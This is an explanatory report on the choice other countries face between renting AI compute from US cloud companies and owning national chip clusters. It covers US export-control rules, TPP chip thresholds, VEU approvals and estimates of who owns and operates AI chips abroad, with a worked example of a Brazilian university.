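# Renting AI compute from US cloud companies or owning the chips: the choice facing other countries

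## What does it mean to rent AI compute or to own it?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. A government, university or company outside the United States can rent chips from a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company (here mainly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud). Or it can build an owned national cluster, which is a set of linked AI chips that belong to the country's own government, universities or firms, regardless of where the chips were made.

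US export rules affect the choice because American companies design most of the chips. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries while giving American cloud companies an easier way to build there. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, but the replacement also favours US companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists five countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) where selling advanced AI chips to a local buyer now requires a US licence, while selling them to a qualifying US-headquartered company does not.

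### Chips, clusters and cloud regions

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. The usual standard for comparison is the H100 from the American company Nvidia, though newer chips exist. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood lists it with 80 gigabytes of memory and a maximum power draw of 700 watts. A language model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs several H100s with fast links between them.

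A cluster is a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one problem. A data centre is the building that houses clusters and supplies them with electricity, cooling, network connections and guards. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which a cloud company sells its services. A region need not contain any AI chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) surveyed nine large cloud providers and, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, counted 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Researchers in a country that has a cloud region may therefore still have to send their AI work abroad.

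That work comes in two main kinds, training and inference. The January 2025 rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), explains training in plain terms. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.) A model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. At first its output is meaningless. Training means feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. Inference means running the model with its finished weights to answer a question or complete a task.

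Training and inference make different demands on a site. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates training as bursty and very heavy on the network because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized, which also makes a training job hard to move. Inference draws power more steadily, and an operator can copy the model to several sites but will want it near its users. (Cruzes works for Ciena, which sells network equipment, and gives networks a large role in the argument.) A training job is hard to move mostly once it is running. Before then, it can go to any suitable cluster with room, because no user is waiting for a reply. So a country can send its training abroad more easily than its inference, if the law lets the data travel.

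### One job by two routes

Suppose a public university in Brazil wants to adapt a freely downloadable language model to the clinical notes of Portuguese-speaking doctors. This is a small training job because the model already exists and the university only trains it further on its own data. Say the job needs 64 H100 chips for three weeks.

If the university rents, it pays for remote use of hardware, including the chips, that the cloud company has already bought and continues to own. This is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The university's staff pick a region, upload the model and the notes, run the job, download the new weights and release the chips. The cloud company replaces failed parts and runs the network and the software that divides machines among customers. The university maintains any software it installs on the machines.

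Cloud companies normally encrypt stored data and manage the keys, though a customer can arrange to hold its own. Holding the keys does not by itself prevent the cloud company from accessing the data, because chips ordinarily have to work on decrypted data. Some newer chips can isolate a customer's data during processing, which makes such access harder.

Who pays for idle chips depends on the contract. If the university rents on demand, it stops paying for the chips when it releases them, and the cloud company has to find another customer. If it has reserved them for a year in return for a lower price, it pays whether it uses them or not.

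If the university buys the chips instead, it (or a ministry on its behalf) puts out a tender for eight servers with eight chips each and takes ownership on delivery. Because the buyer is Brazilian, the sale needs a US export licence. The 64 chips alone can draw about 45 kilowatts. Cruzes puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, so the university must spread the servers over several racks or pay for liquid cooling. Its own engineers install the software, schedule the jobs and deal with breakdowns. They hold the administrator passwords, the encryption keys and the key to the room.

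The university also pays for every idle hour. Three weeks is about 6 percent of a year, so utilisation, the share of available chip-hours that does useful work, will be very low unless other departments or universities run jobs too.

Whether the university rents or owns the chips, it ends up with the adapted weights, which it can copy and run elsewhere, subject to the original model's licence. A customer who instead pays a company for each query to a finished model usually never holds the weights.

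### What "domestic" can mean

A minister might describe either a Google cloud region in São Paulo or a university's own cluster as domestic compute. Other terms in this area are also loosely defined. AII's *The Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026) says buyers are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to "sovereign" compute without an agreed definition, and proposes a framework with seven dimensions. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu use three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that sell the chips.

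Three levels work well for hyperscalers, which mostly run the machines they own, but less well for a university that keeps its chips in someone else's building. It helps to ask five questions about any installation.

The first is where the chips are, which matters legally because a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory. The second is who owns the chips, and so who can sell them, pledge them against a loan or remove them. The third is who runs the machines from day to day and has administrator access. Cruzes makes a related distinction between legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership) and operational sovereignty (the practical ability to see what a system is doing, decide how to respond and act). A state could own a cluster outright and still depend on a foreign contractor to do these things.

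The operator's home jurisdiction comes fourth. Even if a cloud company runs its Brazilian region through a Brazilian subsidiary with Brazilian staff, American law can still apply if the parent company is American. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains this through the nationality principle of international law, under which a state can claim authority over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. The usual example is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law on access to data that providers hold. Several governments can therefore claim authority over the same building. The paper notes that such a claim doesn't guarantee control, because whether a government gets its way depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

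The fifth question is who supplies the hardware and software, including the spare parts and updates that arrive after the sale.

For the Brazilian university, the usual arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Location | Owner of the chips | Who runs the machines | Operator's home jurisdiction | Hardware and software supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company's cloud region abroad | Foreign country | Cloud company | Cloud company | United States | Mostly US-designed; the cloud company chooses |
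| US company's cloud region in Brazil | Brazil | Cloud company | Cloud company, perhaps with local staff | United States | Mostly US-designed; the cloud company chooses |
| Rented floor space with locally owned chips | Brazil | University or Brazilian firm | The owner; the landlord runs power, cooling and entry | Brazil for the machines; the landlord may be foreign | Mostly US-designed; the owner chooses |
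| State-owned cluster | Brazil | Brazilian state | Public body or its contractor | Brazil, unless the contractor is foreign | Mostly US-designed; the state chooses |

The first and second rows differ only in location. The third row is harder to classify because one company can run the building while another runs the machines. Richardson and colleagues count Equinix, an American company that rents out data-centre space, as an operator by default, although its tenants often own and run the machines inside. Someone concerned about access to data would probably give more weight to the tenant, while someone worried about the power going off would look at Equinix.

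Real projects often mix these arrangements. Of the 775 data-centre projects outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues catalogued, 537 involved another country's government or companies. In sovereign cloud products, a cloud company adds local controls over data, staff, operation or ownership. These products fall somewhere between the second and fourth rows.

A buyer can compare renting and owning on five grounds. The first is cost and pricing power, meaning what an hour of useful computing costs and who can raise the price. Data law covers the rules on where data may go and the powers of governments to demand it. Cutoff risk is the chance that a company or a government stops the service, the supply of chips or the updates. Skills are what local engineers learn to do. Control is the power to decide who uses the machines, for what and on which terms.

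### Export licences, and why Washington controls chips from Taiwan

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. BIS's *Part 734*, a chapter of the Export Administration Regulations, sets out what the American system covers. It includes everything in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world. Under the foreign-direct-product rule, it also includes certain foreign-made goods if they are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that makes them, or a major component of that plant, is such a direct product. Nvidia's chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, which build them from American designs with the help of American machines, so they fall under US control even if they never enter the United States. The same is true of Korean memory chips. *Understanding the Biden Administration's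 Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes US power over Samsung and SK Hynix to the American equipment in their plants.

The rule's reach has grown. Washington applied it to suppliers of the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In January 2025, BIS extended the version for advanced AI chips to destinations worldwide. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept that extension but removed most of the surrounding provisions.

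Whether an item covered by the regulations needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If a sale does need one, the outcome depends largely on the policy officials use to review applications. Under a presumption of approval, most applicants can expect to receive a licence. CSIS points out that what newspapers call a ban is often a licence requirement with a "presumption of denial". The controls also apply to re-exports and to transfers within a country, so the Brazilian university may still need American permission to sell its chips to another university in Brazil, even though it owns them outright.

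### How the rules count chips

Chips differ too much in computing power to compare supplies by counting chips, so US rules measure total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A TPP of 2,400 corresponds to 150 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 75 trillion on 32-bit numbers (Chiao, 2023, *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*). BIS began to use the measure for AI chips in 2023, after Nvidia designed chips for China that fell below the earlier thresholds.

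Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,840, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. The H100 has the same processing performance, as the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, notes in IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. That gives a rough conversion into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = total TPP ÷ 15,800

The university's 64 chips come to about 1.01 million TPP. Under the November 2026 rule, chips totalling more than 12 million TPP need a licence if they are for a data centre that serves companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. This threshold equals about 760 H100s, or twelve clusters the size of the university's. Huawei's Ascend 910C, at 12,032 TPP, counts as roughly three-quarters of an H100.

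TPP measures only arithmetic performance. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it has more and faster memory, and IFP rates it as better for inference. Two countries with the same total TPP could therefore differ a good deal in how many users they can serve.

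## Who owns the AI chips installed outside the United States?

Nobody has published a full list of the world's AI chips with their owners and locations. Cloud companies treat the number of chips in each cloud region as highly confidential. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten specialists for *Compute North vs. Compute South*, including three from hyperscalers, and none would or could say how many chips any region held. Researchers have therefore counted what they can observe from outside, such as the cloud regions on offer, announced building projects, chip makers' revenue and customs records.

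### The Oxford census of cloud regions

Alongside the interviews, the same researchers, two of them at the Oxford Internet Institute, took a census in October 2023. They went through the websites and customer interfaces of six cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. For each region they noted which of five Nvidia chip models a customer could rent. At least one was available in 101 regions in 30 countries.

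Nvidia had designed two of the five models to get round American restrictions on China, and neither turned up anywhere. The classification therefore used the other three: the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100, then the most powerful. The 17 countries with A100s or H100s, including the United States and China, made up the "Compute North", because those chips suit training. Another 13 countries had only V100s, which are slow for training but adequate for inference, and these made up the "Compute South". Every other country fell into the "Compute Desert". The paper gives no total for the Desert, but 28 of the 30 places with AI chips are members of the United Nations (Hong Kong and Taiwan are not), which leaves about 165 member states without any. They include all the poorest countries and some rich ones, such as Norway and Qatar.

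Brazil was in the Compute South. Only one of its five cloud regions offered any of the listed chips, and those were V100s. H100s were available in nine regions worldwide, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

Export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why Brazil had none. The interviewees' main explanation was that the first large group of companies training AI models was in the United States, so cloud companies put their strongest clusters there. Developers elsewhere could usually send their training jobs to those clusters without much loss of performance, so cloud companies had little reason to build similar ones abroad. They had more reason to do so for inference, which works best near users.

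The census counts a region with a handful of A100s the same as one with thousands. It leaves out Google's own AI chips, smaller cloud companies, private clusters and state supercomputers. Finland, for example, is classed as part of the Compute Desert because its only cloud region offered none of the listed chips, yet the Finnish town of Kajaani has LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD. The census also makes no distinction by the cloud company's nationality, so a Huawei region and a Google region add equally to the host country's total.

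Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *AI Compute Sovereignty* later repeated the census with nine cloud companies, which have roughly 70 percent of the world market, and, unlike the earlier census, recorded nationality. It found 132 regions with AI chips, up from 101, but some of the increase comes from adding three companies.

### Where the chips have gone since

Newer estimates measure computing power instead of counting regions. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States. About 10 percent is in China, including chips made there, which leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries.

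Epoch worked this out in October 2026, mainly from customs records. This was possible because plants in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most cross a border on the way to their buyers. The American share is still growing. It reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site. China had about 18 percent of the chips by number but only 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

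Customs records can misstate which country chips are in. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared both countries' records of the same trade for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An estimate based only on Malaysia's records would therefore count servers as being in Malaysia when they are probably running in China.

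Locating individual sites avoids this problem but covers much less. Epoch's list of very large AI data centres had just over 60 entries in July 2026, three of them Chinese. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, puts their combined capacity at about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, though some of the sites are still under construction. Most AI compute is therefore in places that no public list identifies. Counts of data centres of every size don't fill this gap, because an ordinary data centre may have no AI chips. Stanford HAI (2026) reports 5,427 data centres in the United States in its *AI Index Report 2026*, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

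Some rich countries have also lost ground. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan as marginal in AI supercomputing, although all three are strong in traditional supercomputing. It adds that a supercomputer's users may be in another country, since many of these systems can be rented over the internet.

### Who runs the data centres abroad

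Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 projects and looked for the companies behind them. To find the projects, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies. They checked the results by hand and searched further where Perplexity found nothing. By the third quarter of 2024, they had found projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

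The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it. They started with a list of well-known companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Huawei, Alibaba and France's Orange, and treated them as operators by default. They then reviewed each case and removed companies that had supplied only money or hardware. Few projects disclose their chips, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

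| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company or body outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but those projects accounted for almost half of the investment, so they were much larger on average than the others. The companies' share was higher still among projects that reportedly involved AI.

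The paper concludes that foreign companies operated projects worth about 53 percent of the investment. That figure seems slightly too high, because it counts Chinese companies as foreign even inside China. Those companies account for 5 percent of the total, but their projects outside China account for only 1 percent. Counting the rest as domestic lowers the foreign share to about 49 percent and raises the domestic share to about 15 percent.

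American companies were the only identified operators, by investment, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. American operators were common across the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East, while Chinese operators were concentrated in Africa (Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, for example) and South Asia. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, more than $10 billion of projects had no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Some of these projects may have local operators, and others may not have announced one.

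The percentages are rough for several reasons. The wording of the search probably favoured projects advertised as sovereign, and Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources. A dollar buys different amounts of computing in different countries. Some planned data centres may never open, since 12 percent of all projects, and 30 percent in Malaysia and Pakistan, had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations. The data also stop in 2024, before much of the recent construction.

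### Who owns the chips

The company that operates AI chips may not own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership directly by dividing the number of chips each vendor has sold among buyers. For Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Epoch AI assigns chips designed by Google and Amazon to the company that designed them, and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers.

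Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All except Meta, which has no cloud business, rent chips to outside customers. Google alone owned about 25 percent, equivalent to some 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

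That leaves about 24 percent for everyone else, and much of it is American too. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, owns most of the chips it uses, and the cloud company CoreWeave has enough to be one of OpenAI's main suppliers. So governments, universities and companies in countries other than the United States and China must own less than 24 percent between them. Nobody has shown how much less, and Epoch has no full breakdown of the remaining owners.

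Their position may have improved a little since then. Nvidia reported that the five accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre sales in the quarter ending January 2026, but that other customers led the growth in those sales.

Epoch's count assigns chips to their owners, not their users. Chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's, and so would the Brazilian university's 64 chips if it rented them from Microsoft. The count also omits smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimated at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. Their omission probably explains part of the gap between China's 5 percent share by ownership and its 10 percent share by location. The count doesn't record where chips are either, so a Google chip in São Paulo is counted the same as one in Iowa.

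### A country's territory and a country's firms

The Cambridge study *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the nationality of firms from where they operate across the AI supply chain, from raw materials to data centres. It divides the chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity, and covers 47 countries and territories. For each place, Liu and Turobov count the elements that its own firms supply, even if they produce them abroad, and separately count the elements that any firm, domestic or foreign, produces or delivers there.

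Vietnam's firms supply one element, while its territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Switzerland's firms supply nine, and its territory hosts one. The same distinction applies to Zambia, where Richardson and colleagues found Chinese operators. A data centre there adds to the activity on Zambian territory, but if a Chinese company runs it, the corporate link is to China. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

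The study counts each element once, regardless of how many firms supply it or how much they make, so Vietnam's four elements could be worth more than Switzerland's nine, or far less. Most of the elements are also unrelated to who owns finished chips, so the study is more useful for the distinction it draws than as a measure of compute.

### How far other countries depend on American companies

According to Epoch, about 72 percent of AI compute is in the United States and about 28 percent is abroad. Five American companies own about 71 percent of the total, but these are not all the same chips as the 72 percent, because the five often build abroad and other American companies own chips in the United States. The percentages alone are consistent with the five owning none of the chips abroad or almost all of those outside China.

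Richardson and colleagues' figures come closest to answering this question, although they cover operators rather than owners. US companies run projects that account for 48 percent of the investment outside the United States if none of the unidentified operators are American, and 84 percent if all of them are. For AI projects, the range is 56 to 81 percent. Even the low figures are far above the share the paper could trace to domestic operators.

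Even a cluster that a country owns is likely to contain American-designed chips. Every AI project whose GPU type Richardson and colleagues could identify used an American design, and US companies were involved as operator, owner, funder or supplier in 93 percent of AI investment. Huawei is the main alternative, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

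Most countries now depend on American companies for their chips, and many also depend on them to run the data centres. A government can't tell from this whether to rent or buy. American companies may have a large share abroad because renting from them is the better deal, or because they could get chips when local buyers couldn't.

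## How did the 2025 US rule favour American cloud companies as hosts?

Under the January 2025 rule, only companies from the United States and 18 allied countries could apply for an approval that let them build data centres in almost any country without their chips counting towards the host country's limit. A local company that wanted a large cluster at home had to win a narrower approval with more conditions, or compete with other buyers for chips under the limit. BIS published the rule in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025 and told exporters to comply from 15 May. It never enforced the rule and later rescinded it, so the only evidence of how the rule would have worked is its text and analysts' predictions from the time.

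### Which countries the rule restricted

Before the 2025 rule, buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and many other countries could import advanced AI chips freely. Patel, Nishball and Xie of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chips and data centres, point out in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) that buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia already needed a licence for any quantity. The rule required a licence for every destination in the world, then set out exemptions.

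The broadest exemption covered the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these countries could buy chips for use in any of them without a licence, once they had signed a certification about how they would use the chips. BIS said it chose these countries because their governments had measures to stop advanced technology from reaching hostile countries, and because their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

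Arms-embargoed countries (Country Group D:5, which includes China) and Macau still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries were in what commentators called Tier 2, so Brazil, India, Israel, Mexico, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland faced the same restrictions as Yemen.

A company's nationality depended on its headquarters and its ultimate parent company. Patel and colleagues give the example of the Swedish carmaker Volvo, which would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it. Because location alone was not enough, a Brazilian company that wanted chips for a data centre in Spain could not use the exemption for Spain.

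### Small orders and the country allocation

A buyer in a Tier 2 country could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The Brazilian university's 64 chips would have used less than 4 percent of that limit. The university would have signed a statement that it was under the limit, and the seller would have sent BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. The seller had to notify BIS beforehand only for shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

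The exception covered direct exports but not sales through distributors or transfers within a country, which would have been a problem for buyers who normally order from a local dealer. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group couldn't get a higher limit by ordering through subsidiaries. BIS did not explain whether several public universities would have counted as separate buyers or as a single buyer, the state.

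Chip owners from favoured countries had more freedom even with small orders. If they owned chips that another company operated, they could count them towards the operator's annual limit instead of their own. An American owner could therefore have placed chips with several Brazilian operators and used each one's limit, while a Brazilian owner could use only its own limit.

A buyer without special approval needed a licence to get more than 1,700 H100s in a year. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to the buyer's country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. After that it would refuse. This was a single allocation for 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in the first year would have had to wait. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and a licence generally lasted one year. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances about protecting chips could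 have its country's allocation raised to up to double, or about 100,000 H100s.

Every Tier 2 country had the same allocation. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that India would have had the same ceiling as the Solomon Islands. That ceiling, 50,000 H100s, is far more than a small island state is likely to want, but it covers only a single large project in India. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts the cost of that many H100s at roughly $1.25 billion. Patel and colleagues calculate that one cloud company could use up a country's allocation with a cluster of about 13,000 GB300s, a newer Nvidia product.

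The allocation capped computing power at an amount that stayed the same for three years, which was a difficulty because AI developers needed more compute every year. CSIS describes the allocation as shrinking, since it would cover fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. That is slightly misleading, because a country could have had the same amount of compute from 13,000 new chips as from 50,000 old ones.

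### The two data-centre approvals

Larger projects could avoid the country allocation through the validated end user (VEU) scheme, under which the Commerce Department approves a company in advance. BIS had opened the scheme to data centres in October 2024, and the January 2025 rule split it in two.

National VEU was open to companies from anywhere except the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Each approval covered one country and had its own ceiling, which started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025. The ceiling would have risen to about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 (5.064 billion TPP) in 2027. Several companies could have held approvals in the same country, each with a full ceiling. BIS set the ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

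Universal VEU was open only to companies from the favoured countries. One authorisation covered sites in every country except Macau and those under arms embargoes. A company could place at most 25 percent of its total AI compute, including that of its parents and subsidiaries, outside the favoured countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside them. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

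| Route into a Tier 2 country | Who could use it | Ceiling | In H100-equivalents | Counted against the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Almost any buyer | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licence | Buyers without VEU approval | 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or up to twice that with assurances | About 50,000, or up to 100,000 | Yes |
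| National VEU | Approved companies from any country not arms-embargoed | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027, per company per country | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal VEU | Approved companies from the United States and 18 allies | 7% of the company's compute per country, 25% across all Tier 2 countries | Depends on the company | No |

BIS also aimed to decide complete Universal VEU applications within 30 days, and it could not add conditions beyond a standard list. The paragraph on National VEU contained no such target and let BIS add location-specific requirements. National VEU applicants had to submit a list of current and potential customers and show that they could prove the chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

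A National VEU could also depend on diplomacy. One passage of the rule allowed BIS to seek assurances from the host government before granting one. The scheme's guidelines required an arrangement between the two governments for companies from Tier 2 countries. A Brazilian company could therefore have met every technical standard and still had to wait for the Brazilian and US governments to agree.

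A company with Universal VEU status also had to file paperwork, including 180 days' notice before it sent chips to a new data centre, but it didn't have to apply again for each country.

### A cloud company with a million chips

Suppose an American cloud company owns 1 million H100-equivalents and has Universal VEU status. It must keep at least 750,000 in the favoured countries, including at least 500,000 in the United States. That leaves up to 250,000 for Tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them.

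If the company had put 70,000 chips in Brazil, it would have installed more than the country's whole allocation of 50,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips sent to companies with either approval would not have reduced the allocation, so Brazilian buyers could still have applied for their 50,000. Three American companies of this size could have brought 210,000 chips to Brazil. Under the rule, Brazil could therefore have hosted a lot of compute, most of it owned by American companies.

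The company's limit would also have grown with its business. If it had doubled its total to 2 million chips, it could have had 140,000 in Brazil, while Brazil's allocation would still have been 50,000.

Allied companies could apply for Universal VEU approval on the same terms as American ones, but it was most valuable to the companies with the most chips, and the largest owners are American. The approval let a company put up to 7 percent of its total in a single Tier 2 country, so a company needed about 715,000 H100-equivalents before its limit exceeded a country allocation. Google, with roughly 5 million, would have been allowed 350,000 in one such country. A French cloud company with 20,000 could have put only 1,400 in Brazil, fewer than any Brazilian buyer could have imported in a year through small orders.

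A local company with National VEU status could have had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in Brazil by the third quarter of 2025, more than the American company in the example, and 320,000 by 2027. Once both companies were approved, the local one would not necessarily have had less compute. The American company's advantage was that it could get approval more easily and use it in more places.

American companies with neither approval may also have had an advantage. ArentFox Schiff reads the rule as presuming approval for licence applications from any recipient whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a favoured country. It is unclear from the wording whether that presumption would have applied to a site in Brazil after Brazil's allocation had run out.

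### Who counted as the owner

The company that owned the chips had to apply for VEU status, even if it rented space in someone else's building. If another company operated the chips, it needed approval too, and for chips under a Universal VEU, the operator had to be a Universal VEU itself. Brazilian companies were not eligible for that status, so an American cloud company could not have installed chips in Brazil under its Universal VEU and hired a Brazilian firm to run them.

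A developer in Malaysia or Brazil with a nearly finished data centre could have waited for a decision on its own National VEU application or leased the space to a hyperscaler that was ready to install chips. CSIS expected most to choose the lease, because developers of large data centres borrow heavily and need paying customers soon after they open. The local company would then have been a landlord, even though the rule did not prohibit it from owning a cluster.

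### Security duties

Both kinds of VEU had to follow the same 19-paragraph guidelines. Their data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. BIS prohibited windows in the core server areas and required either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies had to vet staff, protect shipments, keep records for five years and admit American inspectors. They also had to report the number and type of chips at each site twice a year.

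They also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. CSIS notes that many companies in Tier 2 countries had bought Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap, and that replacing it would have been expensive and technically difficult. Hyperscalers already followed standards similar to the American ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying the company's data centres met the government's highest security standards.

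A validated end user also had to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". The Bureau of Industry and Security did not say who might seize them, but the wording is broad enough to include the host government.

### Renting for training and access through APIs

The rule also restricted what a Tier 2 customer could do with rented chips. A VEU needed permission from BIS to rent hardware to a company from outside the favoured countries for training a closed-weight model (one whose developer has not published the weights) with 10^26 or more operations. It also needed permission to train such a model for itself at a site outside those countries.

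Reaching the limit of 10^26 operations would take 50,000 H100s about two months, assuming each chip sustains 40 percent of the roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second implied by its TPP. The Brazilian university's job would use about one two-thousandth of the limit. BIS also exempted adapted versions of published models, such as the university's, unless the further training itself took a very large amount of computing.

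The restriction thus affected only a few renters directly, but it could have reduced the privacy of others, because a cloud company can't enforce such a limit without some idea of what its large customers are doing. Patel and colleagues expected cloud companies to put monitoring software on machines they had previously rented out with little supervision.

BIS imposed no new limit on access to finished models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send queries to a model on someone else's machines. Customers could also keep renting hardware for inference. BIS allowed both because it was trying to control the physical location of large clusters and of the weights of the most advanced models. API users cannot copy the weights or remove the developer's safeguards. BIS also saw API access as the way for people in other countries to benefit from advanced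 AI. It promised not to restrict APIs or rented inference unless it put equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States.

The rules on weights gave American hosts a further advantage, unrelated to the number of chips. A company from a favoured country could keep the weights of its most advanced closed models in a Tier 2 country if the site was secure enough. The VEU guidelines also required a company from a favoured country to own or operate the site. A data centre owned and operated by a Brazilian company with National VEU status could have run published models and less advanced closed ones, but not a closed American model above the threshold. To use such a model, Brazilians would have had to connect to an American or allied company's data centre.

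### The government's reasons

BIS worried that chips sold to one country would be diverted to another. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement. Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents supports the concern. Large, inspected data centres with regular chip counts would have made diversion harder. Patel and colleagues noted that small orders would have been a weak point, because smugglers could have set up many shell companies and placed a small order through each. At 1,700 H100s each, about 390 buyers could have acquired 660,000 in a year.

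BIS also worried about theft of model weights. A thief has to move chips physically, but can copy weights anywhere in moments, and no one can then recover them. BIS justified the strict security duties by arguing that even one theft could give a hostile government or terrorist group permanent use of a model that might help it build weapons or attack computer networks.

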